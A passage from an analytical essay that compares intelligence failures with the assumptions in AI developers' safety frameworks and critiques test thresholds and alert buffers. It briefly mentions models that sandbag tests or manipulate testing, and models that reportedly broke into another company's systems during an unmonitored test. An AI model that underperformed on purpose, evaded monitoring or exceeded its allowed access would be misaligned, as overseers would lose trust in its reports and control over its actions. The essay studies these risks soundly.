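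Promising a warning was arguably the more dangerous of the two errors. Israel kept only a small force at the front because it expected enough warning to send reinforcements. If the army had doubted that a warning would come, it could have misjudged Sadat's intentions and still suffered less.

### Hamas's attack from Gaza, 2023

Fifty years later, Israel's army again relied on a belief about what its enemy wanted. Many officers thought that Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, was deterred from a large war and preferred calm, with money from Qatar and permits for Gazans to work in Israel. They expected any attack across the border to be small. On 7 October 2023, thousands of Hamas fighters and others broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

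This time, the evidence included a plan for the attack. In November 2023, Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in the New York Times that Israel had obtained a Hamas document of about 40 pages more than a year before the attack. The document, which Israeli officers called "Jericho Wall", described rockets, drones to disable cameras and automatic guns on the border, and a mass assault on towns and bases. In July 2023, an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that Hamas had held an exercise closely resembling the plan. The night before the attack, Israeli intelligence also noticed that phones in Gaza had begun using dozens of Israeli SIM cards.

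Officers mostly treated the plan as an ambition beyond Hamas's abilities. A colonel who replied to the analyst called her scenario "totally imaginative", according to Bergman and Goldman. Senior officers discussed the signs during the final night, but thought these might reflect an exercise or defensive preparations and decided to wait until morning for more information.

The officers had some reason to doubt the plan, since armed groups write many plans they never carry out. But the officers should have given more weight to the exercise, because it suggested that Hamas was acquiring the abilities they thought it lacked.

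In February 2025 the army published summaries of its inquiries into its own conduct. Its investigators found that mistaken beliefs about Hamas had built up over many years and that officers had not seriously considered how they might be wrong. They also found that the army had never prepared to defend the border against a surprise attack on this scale, because it expected intelligence to warn it. Zeira had promised a similar warning in 1973. The inquiries did not examine the government's decisions about Gaza.

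### Iran, 1978: a belief that could explain anything

A photograph could disprove the Cuban estimate. The CIA asked Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, to study its failure to foresee the Iranian revolution, and he found a belief that was much harder to disprove. He published the study in his 2010 book, *Why Intelligence Fails*.

Protests against the Shah, Iran's ruler and an American ally, spread during 1978. The Shah had a large army and a feared secret police, and CIA analysts believed he would use them if his rule was in serious danger. This expectation was sensible, but the analysts also used it to judge how serious the protests were. As long as the Shah did not crack down with full force, they could infer that he did not feel seriously threatened.

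CIA analysts expected the Shah of Iran to use force if protests seriously threatened his rule, so the longer he held back, the safer he appeared. In August 1978, the agency judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. The Shah left the country the following January.

The analysts believed that the Shah would use force if he thought the protests were a serious threat. Jervis points out that hardly any evidence available before the Shah's collapse could have shown that this belief was wrong. A larger protest would not have done so, because the analysts could conclude that the Shah still thought it manageable. They might have noticed the problem if they had asked in advance what a ruler who was unable or unwilling to use force would do differently. Jervis learned that the Shah held back partly because he was ill and reluctant to shed blood, but the analysts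 did not know he had cancer. They also had few contacts among his religious opponents, so a better question might still not have led them to the right answer.

### How weak signs add up

Killian's board complained that nobody had put the signs together. A simple calculation shows how much combining signs can matter. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any week that an enemy is about to attack. Analysts watch for three signs, such as a call-up of reservists, a move of fuel to the border and a change of radio codes. Each sign appears in 60% of the weeks before an attack and in 20% of quiet weeks, so it is three times as likely when an attack is coming.

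An attack would be coming in 200 of 10,000 such weeks, and the other 9,800 would be quiet. The table shows how many weeks would contain each combination of signs.

| Signs that appear | Weeks before an attack | Quiet weeks | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet checked | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| First sign | 120 | 1,960 | 6% |
| First and second | 72 | 392 | 16% |
| All three | 43 | 78 | 36% |

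Multiplying the odds gives the same result. A 2% chance means odds of 1 to 49. Each sign triples the first number, so three signs give odds of 27 to 49, or about 36%.

Suppose three analysts receive one sign each. Each correctly calculates that the chance of an attack is about 6%, decides that this is too low to tell a minister about, and files the report. None of them has made an error, but nobody sees that the chance is 36% given all three signs. A single analyst could also miss this over three days by explaining away each sign as it arrived and starting again from 2%.

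The calculation works only if the signs are independent, meaning that once we know whether an attack is coming, seeing one sign does not make the others more likely. Three refugees who repeat the same rumour provide one sign, so the chance of an attack should stay at about 6%. A military exercise causes a similar problem because it can bring troops, fuel and new radio codes to the border at once, even if no attack will follow. Israel's analysts in 1973 were therefore right not to count every Egyptian movement separately. But an exercise does not usually lead a foreign government to evacuate its advisers' families, so the evacuation deserved more weight.

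The signs also have to be informative. After 200 false reports of missiles in Cuba, another report from an untested source was perhaps only slightly more likely if missiles were there than if they weren't. If it was 1.1 times more likely, three such reports would raise a 2% chance to less than 3%. A clear photograph of an empty field could cancel out several reports.

Finally, the result depends on the analysts' starting estimate. If they first put the chance of an attack at 0.1% instead of 2%, the same three independent signs will raise their estimate to about 3%. Analysts who firmly expect a default future can therefore weigh the evidence correctly and still expect it, so they also need to ask where their starting estimate came from.

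*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies this kind of updating to Pearl Harbor and allows for correlated signs. It also treats the analyst's warning as a choice between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more. Waiting improves the estimate but leaves the leader less time to act.

### Are such failures inevitable?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 World Politics article that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the people who collect information seldom made the worst mistakes, and analysts made them only sometimes. Leaders, who are busy, have their own views and must act on ambiguous evidence, made them more often. More information may not help them, because it often brings more contradictions.

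Betts also argued that every remedy has drawbacks. If analysts always report the worst case, the government will waste money on precautions, may provoke the enemy it fears, and will eventually stop listening. If several agencies give competing views, leaders can become confused or choose the view they like. Appointing someone to disagree can become a ritual that nobody takes seriously. Reforms also weaken as people forget the last disaster. Betts concluded that organisations can make such failures somewhat less frequent but should prepare to survive the ones that still happen.

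Reforms can also push analysts into the opposite mistake. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme had been more advanced than American intelligence had believed. In 2002, American analysts wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding the programme and had chemical and biological weapons. Jervis also studied this failure and found that analysts had taken the lack of firm evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. Their reasoning had the same flaw as their reasoning about Iran, though this time they saw a danger that did not exist.

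False alarms are the most obvious drawback of acting on warnings. In the worked example, a country that mobilised whenever it saw all three signs would do so 121 times in 10,000 weeks, and 78 of those alarms would be false. That might be acceptable to a country whose survival was at risk, but each false alarm would make the next warning easier to ignore. Wohlstetter describes how, after an earthquake in Alaska, some coastal towns in northern California received timely warnings of a tidal wave but were unprepared, because earlier warnings had sounded the same and no wave had followed.

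Hindsight makes these mistakes look more foolish than they were. Wohlstetter compares people who study a past surprise to someone who finds the clues in a detective story easy to spot after reading the last page first. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1975. He gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings. People who had heard an ending, true or not, judged it to have been likelier all along, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Members of an inquiry also know the outcome, and they can't forget it by trying to be fair.

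These cases are also a biased sample, because Cuba, Israel and Iran are famous only because the analysts were wrong. When a service holds a firm belief, explains away some contrary reports and turns out to be right, nobody appoints a commission and researchers seldom write about it. Kent was defending his own office when he said that formal estimates had correctly predicted what foreign governments would do in hundreds of cases, but his point is sound. Looking only at failures can show that confident beliefs sometimes lead to surprise, but not how often, or whether services with less confident beliefs do better.

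These objections rule out a popular reading of the cases, that the truth was plain and only stubborn people missed it. In September 1962, a fair-minded analyst could well have thought missiles in Cuba were unlikely. It is also hard to know whether a better process would have produced the right prediction in any of the four cases.

Some of the criticisms would be just as valid if no attack or revolution had followed. Kent's office should have tested its assumption about what Moscow understood and put its caution about missiles in the conclusions, even if the ships had carried none. The CIA's belief about the Shah would have been impossible to test even if he had stayed in power. Israel's army relied twice on getting a warning in time, and it could have questioned that assumption in any peaceful year.

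A warning also doesn't have to show that an attack is likely to justify acting on it. Kent argued that the new reports in early October 1962 could at most have justified softening the estimate and noting a new uncertainty, and he doubted that this would have moved the government to take drastic action. He was probably right, but the government only needed to send a reconnaissance plane over Cuba. The flight carried a real risk, as the loss of the U-2 over China had shown, but the risk was much smaller than that of an invasion or a blockade, and a fairly small chance of missiles was enough to justify it.

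## What future do AI developers' safety frameworks take for granted?

AI developers publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can look for the assumptions in advance, whereas a government's beliefs about its enemies usually stay secret until an inquiry opens the files. Outsiders can use Dewar's method here too, by finding a choice the developer made and asking what sort of future would make it sensible.

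Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 on 17 April. Its counterparts are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI was revising version 2 but still used its thresholds to judge Astra. OpenAI's newer *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and external release.

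The three frameworks share at least six load-bearing assumptions, though they don't all depend on each one equally.

| Load-bearing assumption | Clause that shows it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm follows foreseeable paths | Google derives its thresholds from "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. OpenAI tracks a danger only if staff can describe how AI would cause it. | A catastrophe through an ability that nobody was tracking |
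| A model below every threshold is acceptable | Google deems such a model acceptable to develop and release. OpenAI's safety advisers may recommend "no further action". | Serious harm from a model that had passed its tests |
| Most safeguards can wait for external release | Google requires safeguards against misuse "only for external deployment". OpenAI requires most of its safeguards before release, and during development only for the most dangerous models. | Harm from a model in training or in use by staff |
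| Tests reveal ability | OpenAI lets scores on automated tests decide whether anyone looks further. | A model that hides an ability, or a new technique that brings one out later |
| Progress leaves time between tests | Google designs its alerts to give warning before the next full assessment. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. | A model that goes from raising no alert to crossing a threshold between two tests |
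| Rivals will keep going | Anthropic recommends safeguards for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". | A law or agreement that makes every developer slow down |

### Dangers that developers can foresee

Google sets its thresholds by working backwards from the harms it can foresee to the minimum abilities a model would need to cause them. This has produced thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. If a harm could arise in a way that nobody has described, no threshold covers it, and a model could become able to cause it that way without triggering any response.

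OpenAI is more selective. It tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria:

- Someone can describe a plausible way for AI to cause the harm.
- Staff can measure the ability involved.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- People could not already do it with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

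The most revealing requirement is that staff can measure the ability. It makes sense in a future where people know how to test for the worst dangers. OpenAI puts many of the dangers that don't meet this requirement into "research categories", which it studies but sets no thresholds for. In version 2 of its framework, these include models that deliberately do badly in tests and models that undermine their own safeguards.

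OpenAI also removed persuasion from its list in version 2, because it thought that the danger did not meet its criteria and that much of the remedy lay with society. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that such a framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems. He noted that the first version had described a level of persuasive ability that society could not hope to handle, even with advance notice. Google still has what it calls an exploratory threshold for manipulation. OpenAI covers manipulation in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union.

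The three companies are building similar technology, but their lists of dangers differ. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, although hacking ability is what put Astra at OpenAI's highest level. Anthropic writes that its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and that it handles others elsewhere. That division is reasonable, but the differences show how much each list depends on the judgement of the people who wrote it.

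No developer can set a threshold for a danger that nobody has imagined. Developers can only keep looking for new areas of risk, which Google commits to doing. Treating the existing list of risks as complete is dangerous.

### What happens below a threshold

Google considers a model acceptable if it reaches none of the thresholds, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to a catastrophe. Thresholds are useful because they force a decision, but the developer's duties change all at once when a model reaches one, even though the danger usually rises gradually.

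Suppose that 1,000 people want to release a pathogen, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI, which would lead to 0.1 attacks on average. A model exactly at the threshold raises each person's chance to 1 in 1,000, or one attack on average. A slightly weaker model raises it to 1 in 1,250, or 0.8 attacks. The weaker model adds 0.7 attacks and the stronger one adds 0.9, but only the stronger one must have special safeguards. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general, and it is worse for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

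In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what OpenAI's framework permits, requires and encourages. They found that it calls for tests of only a small minority of the risks in a database compiled at MIT, and that it encourages OpenAI to release models with a medium level of dangerous ability. They also pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive can approve the release of more dangerous models. The finding about medium-level models is a more serious criticism than the finding about tests, because the database includes many harms that are far from catastrophic and that OpenAI deals with elsewhere.

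The developers have partly addressed this problem. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers models with enough situational awareness and stealth that Google can't rule out their undermining human control. Anthropic now assesses the overall risk from all its released models, whether or not they have crossed a threshold, but its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy usually decide whether that risk is acceptable.

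### Safeguards that wait for release

Most of Google's misuse safeguards are meant to stop misuse by customers. Google does not require them for internal use or further development, and believes that background checks and access limits deal with the risk of misuse by its own staff. It also requires a full assessment of a new model's dangerous abilities before the first external release, but sets no such deadline for internal use.

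This approach suits a future in which the main danger is malicious outsiders better than one in which models do much of the company's own research. Google recognises the difference, and for models that might act against its wishes or speed up AI research, it requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses, such as building security systems, as well as for external release. But it does not require those safeguards for further development, when researchers make the model more capable. Protections against theft of the model's weights are separate, and Google can apply them earlier.

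OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". Models at the High level need strong safeguards before release and some protections earlier, including security controls during development. Models at the Critical level need safeguards throughout development, but OpenAI had not specified those safeguards in version 2 of the framework. It promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified them, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

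Postponing the hardest rules was efficient if OpenAI would have time to write them later. It also saved the company from designing safeguards for a model whose abilities it could only guess at. But on 1 September, while version 2's thresholds were still in use, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

OpenAI no longer plans as if most of the danger begins at release. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. On 28 September it went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

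Anthropic's policy depends least on this assumption. Its risk reports cover some models that only its staff use, including at least any that it uses for large-scale research without human direction. If the company concludes that such a model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. But by then staff may have been using the model for weeks.

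### Do tests find everything a model can do?

To bring out a model's full ability, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, at its highest settings and with the best software tools available. OpenAI still treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people will probably find ways to get more out of it later.

However, OpenAI's safety advisers can also conclude from those tests that a model has not crossed a threshold, if it scores below levels that staff chose beforehand. This is consistent with treating the score as a lower bound only if the chosen levels leave a generous margin. OpenAI's newer legal framework does include safety margins, and the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold simply because it could not rule this out.

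A model that deliberately does badly in tests would be harder to deal with. OpenAI proposes finding a better way to draw out the hidden ability, or assuming a cautious upper limit for it. Anthropic acknowledges that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", and gives this as one reason it cannot guarantee that it will meet its own recommendations.

Tests can also become less useful because models do too well on them. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it wrote that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

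For AI research, developers can look at results outside the test. Google may use its own progress as evidence, because it does not expect anyone else to try much harder to speed up AI research with its models. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress roughly doubles in speed and AI is plausibly a major cause. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall, so a year at double speed would bring two years of progress, or an 81-fold gain.

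A model cannot easily fake a company's actual rate of progress, as it might a test result, but staff may need months to tell a lasting acceleration from a temporary one. Anthropic lets itself act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one, which reduces the delay but means relying on a forecast.

### The assumptions that Google DeepMind wrote down

In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they take to mean AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Google's framework refers readers to this paper for more about its safeguards. The researchers state five assumptions about how AI will develop, and explain how these affect their plans:

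1. **The current paradigm continues.** Developers will keep making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data and with better algorithms. Safety researchers can therefore work on methods that suit today's models.
2. **There is no human ceiling.** AI will not stop improving when it matches the best people. Human supervisors will eventually need help from AI to check what more capable systems are doing.
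3. **Timelines are uncertain.** Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so the researchers prefer safeguards that developers can add quickly to existing methods.
4. **Progress may accelerate.** AI that does research could help to build better AI, which would do still more research. People might then have very little time to react to problems, and might need AI to do more of the safety work.
5. **Progress is approximately continuous.** General abilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as the inputs, such as computing power and research effort, increase fairly gradually.

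The researchers' plan depends heavily on the assumption of approximate continuity, which lets them test their methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next one. They can also plan for the abilities that might appear over the next few increases in scale, and leave still more powerful systems for later. They think they would very probably have missed some major problem if AI went in one step from the chatbots of the time to a system that could replace all human economic activity.

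The frameworks rely on AI progress being continuous because it has not looked very abrupt so far. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), a study by David Owen of the research group Epoch AI, gives some idea of how strong this evidence is. Owen used the results of smaller models to predict those of models trained with ten times as much computing power. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for average scores on a collection of difficult tasks, and by about 18 points for individual tasks.

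This difference matters because many dangerous abilities are more like a single task than an average across tasks. General ability could rise smoothly while one skill, such as finding flaws in a particular type of software, improved much faster than anyone expected. That would not disprove DeepMind's assumption, which is about general abilities, but it could still catch a safety team unprepared.

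The history of technology gives less reason to expect gradual progress than the recent history of AI does. In 2020 the research group AI Impacts reported on a search for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. It found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate, including the first nuclear weapons. This shows that such jumps happen, but ten in 38 overstates how common they are, because the group picked many of the trends on the suspicion that they contained a jump.

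Anthropic has relied on a similar assumption. Its first policy called for a safety buffer between the test result that raises an alert and the capability threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because its methods could not predict one with confidence. It judged the risk minimal for now, reasoning that abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions in future.

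These documents are strong evidence that AI developers have, at least sometimes, examined their default futures. DeepMind's researchers named a load-bearing assumption, gave reasons for it and described what could happen if it failed. Polaroid's managers do not seem to have done anything similar for film. OpenAI also does this routinely, at least on paper. When it accepts a risk under its legal framework, it records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its justification. These conditions could serve as signposts if someone regularly checks for them.

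However, writing an assumption down does not guarantee that the people who set budgets and release dates will act on it. Polaroid's engineers knew where photography was going, but that made little difference. DeepMind's paper is also clearer about why continuity matters than about what results would show, early enough to help, that the continuity assumption was failing.

### How early an alert has to come

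Approximate continuity limits how much AI improves for a given increase in computing power and research effort. As DeepMind's researchers acknowledge, it does not limit how much AI improves in six months, because those inputs may grow quickly and AI may speed up the research. A simple calculation shows why this matters for safety buffers.

Suppose that staff can measure a dangerous ability on a scale where the threshold is 100, and that they test for it every six months. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert level, so that level has to be low enough that the next model will not have passed 100 when staff test again. If ability doubles every *d* months and the tests are *t* months apart, ability grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) between tests, and the alert level must be no higher than 100 divided by that factor.

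METR measures one kind of AI ability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026).

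If ability doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, between tests six months apart, so the alert must come at about 55% of the threshold. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, and the alert must come at about 31%.

| Time between tests | Highest safe alert if ability doubles every 7 months | Highest safe alert if ability doubles every 3.6 months |
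|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% of threshold | 82% of threshold |
| 3 months | 74% | 56% |
| 6 months | 55% | 31% |
| 12 months | 30% | 10% |

A developer that set its alert at 55% when progress was slower, and never changed it, could be badly surprised. A model that scored 54 would not trigger the alert, and its successor six months later would score about 171. Ability would grow smoothly throughout, but a developer relying on the test for warning would still face a discontinuity.

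The developer could restore its old margin by testing about every three months instead of every six. But the alert also has to leave time to build safeguards. If that takes six months, the plan has to cover twelve months of progress, and at the faster rate the alert must come at only 10% of the threshold. Nearly every model would trigger an alert that early, so it might be of little use. A developer can instead accept a later alert and hold the model back until the safeguards are ready. Holding it back protects the public from misuse, but not from a model that is already dangerous inside the company.

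These numbers are only illustrative. METR's tasks are largely about software, and nobody knows whether the ability to help with a biological weapon grows at the same rate. A model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't define their thresholds in hours. Google and OpenAI also tie their main tests to new models rather than to a six-month schedule. New models now come out every few months, so the real gap between tests may be shorter.

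Google has anticipated the problem and may test more often, or move its alerts, if the rate of progress suggests that the safety buffer is no longer adequate. This provision is sensible because it requires staff to monitor the assumption that could fail. But Google also writes that it sets its alerts "marginally earlier" than the thresholds, and a marginal gap would be too small at either of METR's rates unless tests were very frequent.

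Anthropic's original rule instead required a test at least every three months, and whenever effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, had grown fourfold. With a sixfold safety buffer between the alert and the threshold, a model just below the alert would still be below the threshold at the next test, however quickly the company got there. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because the science was too immature for it to determine how large the buffer should be. It also lengthened the three-month limit to six months but kept the fourfold trigger. Version 3.4 replaces these rules with a report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis whenever Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A trigger like this is better than a calendar alone when progress is speeding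 up, but it now depends on what staff consider significant.

### Rivals who keep going

Developers have stated their assumption about competitors more openly than most of their other assumptions. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what competitors do from the stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

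OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Google considers similar models already available to the public when it judges how much risk a release would add.

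The industry's behaviour so far supports this assumption well, but the assumption may also be self-fulfilling. Each company can cite the others' plans as evidence that the race will continue, even when those plans depend on the same belief. Anthropic has at least described what it would do if the belief proved wrong. If it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its leading competitors have strong safety measures. But a company cannot easily confirm its competitors' capabilities or safety measures from outside, so these commitments may seldom apply.

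### What outside assessors have found

Barnett and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, criticise these assumptions in *Declare and Justify* (2024). They list what must be true for tests to show that a model is safe. Developers must have thought of every important threat, the test tasks must be good substitutes for the real danger, and the testers must have got the model to show its full ability. For tests to warn about future models, there must also be a milder ability that reliably appears before the dangerous one, with a large enough gap between the two. They think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. They want regulators to make companies state and defend them, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

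Another MIRI essay, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Rogero and colleagues, 2025), argues that the frameworks depend on far more foresight than anyone has. The argument is persuasive for abilities well beyond those of current models, but less so for the next model, because developers have a good deal of evidence from the last one. DeepMind's researchers would probably reply that they claim to plan only a few steps ahead. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether approximate continuity will hold, and whether developers could stop in time if it began to fail.

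The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it oversees that work. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. In SaferAI's ratings from July 2025, Anthropic received 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%.

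Nearly all the companies failed to quantify how much risk they would accept, specify the capability levels at which they would pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks. The last failure bears directly on the assumption that harm follows foreseeable paths. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could score 52% by copying the best practices found across existing frameworks. This helps answer the complaint that the standard is impossibly high, though such a company would still miss almost half the marks.

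The scores measure what a company has published, so a company can gain marks for a promise it does not keep, or lose them for good work it does not describe. They also reflect how the assessors weighted the criteria, and they rely on standards from older industries, which may not suit a technology whose dangers are still poorly understood. Google and Anthropic have rewritten their frameworks since the July ratings, so their scores are a poor guide to the current versions.

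In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, including whether a framework would work if the company followed it and whether the company is likely to follow it. The grades could come from expert surveys, structured group discussions or audits. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI developers' safety practices, gave a more informal assessment in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He thought version 2 was clearly better than its predecessor, especially because it covered the danger from misaligned models in internal use. But he found that it wasn't much of a commitment, because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

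### The case for rules that can change

Developers have good reasons for leaving some of these things open. Anthropic has the most experience writing detailed rules, and it found that some of them made its work worse. Requiring tests every three months led teams to spend time running tests that they could have spent improving them. Tests specified in advance might miss new risks or flag abilities that are well short of dangerous. Lists of safeguards for future models also proved too rigid, so Anthropic now describes the argument a developer should be able to make and leaves open how to make it. Google similarly writes that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, and that it may choose them when a model reaches the threshold.

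Revising a safety framework frequently is a reasonable response to uncertainty about the future. A developer that had fixed all its rules in 2023 would have tied itself to that year's expectations, and people are unlikely to have much respect for a rule that everyone knows is obsolete. Frequent revision can also show that a company is learning. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate.

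But a rule that is easy to change is a poor signpost. If a company commits in advance to stop at a certain test result, everyone can see when that result arrives. Staff who decide afterwards what the result means may explain it away without realizing it, as Israel's analysts did with Egypt's military exercises.

Anthropic's changes to its threshold for automated AI research show how hard it is to tell learning from rationalisation. Version 3.0 of its safety framework, in February 2026, referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April Anthropic explained that it meant progress in what AI can do, not its researchers' productivity. In July it revised the threshold again, so that it would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic's reasoning was that the threshold should detect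 the start of a runaway acceleration, and a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect one.

That reasoning is defensible, but it means AI could take over a large share of the company's research without crossing this part of the threshold, if other causes slowed progress enough to hide the effect. The company made these changes in the same year it reported growing difficulty in ruling out an earlier version of the threshold. It published a list of the changes, so outsiders can see what it altered and when, and judge the reasons for themselves.

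## Which of those expectations have already proved wrong?

Two of these expectations proved wrong in 2026. Anthropic had expected people to recognise when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and had hoped that such moments would prompt governments to act. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and in July some of its models broke into another company's systems during a test that monitoring did not cover.

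### Anthropic's recognisable thresholds

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, large language models did little more than chat. The company described the safeguards for the next level of ability in detail and left those for later levels mostly unspecified.

In February 2026 Anthropic explained how it had thought the policy would reduce risk beyond the company. It had believed each threshold might be an important moment for the whole industry. Anthropic would add its own safeguards, then use its evidence to urge governments and other companies to act too. It had expected that by the time models reached the highest thresholds, the danger would be clear to the world, and governments would help build protections that no company could manage alone.

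Anthropic mostly calls these hopes, so their disappointment is not strictly a failed forecast, but its plan depended on this one. Some of the later safeguards had to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. A RAND report had concluded that securing a model's weights against such attacks was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Unless it got that help, Anthropic could hardly follow its own rules for its most dangerous models without stopping work on those models.

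Parts of the plan worked. The policy pushed staff to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic began using its stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require something like them.

The thresholds, however, were far harder to recognise than Anthropic had expected. Its models clearly came close to some of them, but staff could not tell whether the models had crossed them. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as its main example. Its models now pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But those tests don't show that the risk is high either. A model may answer questions about viruses as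 well as a specialist and still be unable to help a beginner through weeks of laboratory work.

Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If models' abilities in biology doubled every 3.6 months, METR's latest doubling time for software, they would grow more than fivefold during a nine-month trial.

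Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and later led Anthropic's revision, gave a franker account, speaking for himself. Anthropic had added the stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low, but more than nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concluded that imagining a single "risk line" had been a mistake. Models would have had to cross it early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risks, but late enough for campaigners to have a realistic chance of persuading the world.

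It is hard to set a single threshold for action that suits both companies and governments. A careful company should act once it can no longer rule out a danger, but a government worried about slowing its own industry will want strong evidence that the danger is real. Until that evidence exists, the company bears the cost of its safeguards and has only a weak case for asking others to do the same.

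The gap between the points depends partly on politics. A government that regulated AI like medicines, requiring developers to prove their products safe, could have acted on the evidence Anthropic had in May 2025. Karnofsky admits that the early thinking overestimated how many policymakers would favor that approach. This mistake about governments is part of the reason the expectation about thresholds also proved wrong.

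The old rules also put pressure on the people who had to apply them. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross two of the higher thresholds within two years. Declaring that a model had crossed one would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, which he thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, though he is not a neutral judge. Nokia's middle managers had faced similar pressure over their schedules.

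### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics thought so, because Anthropic had given up its commitment to keep the risks from its own models low whatever its competitors did. One critic had expected the company to weaken its commitments eventually, and objected more to its apparent attempt to avoid responsibility for whether governments regulate.

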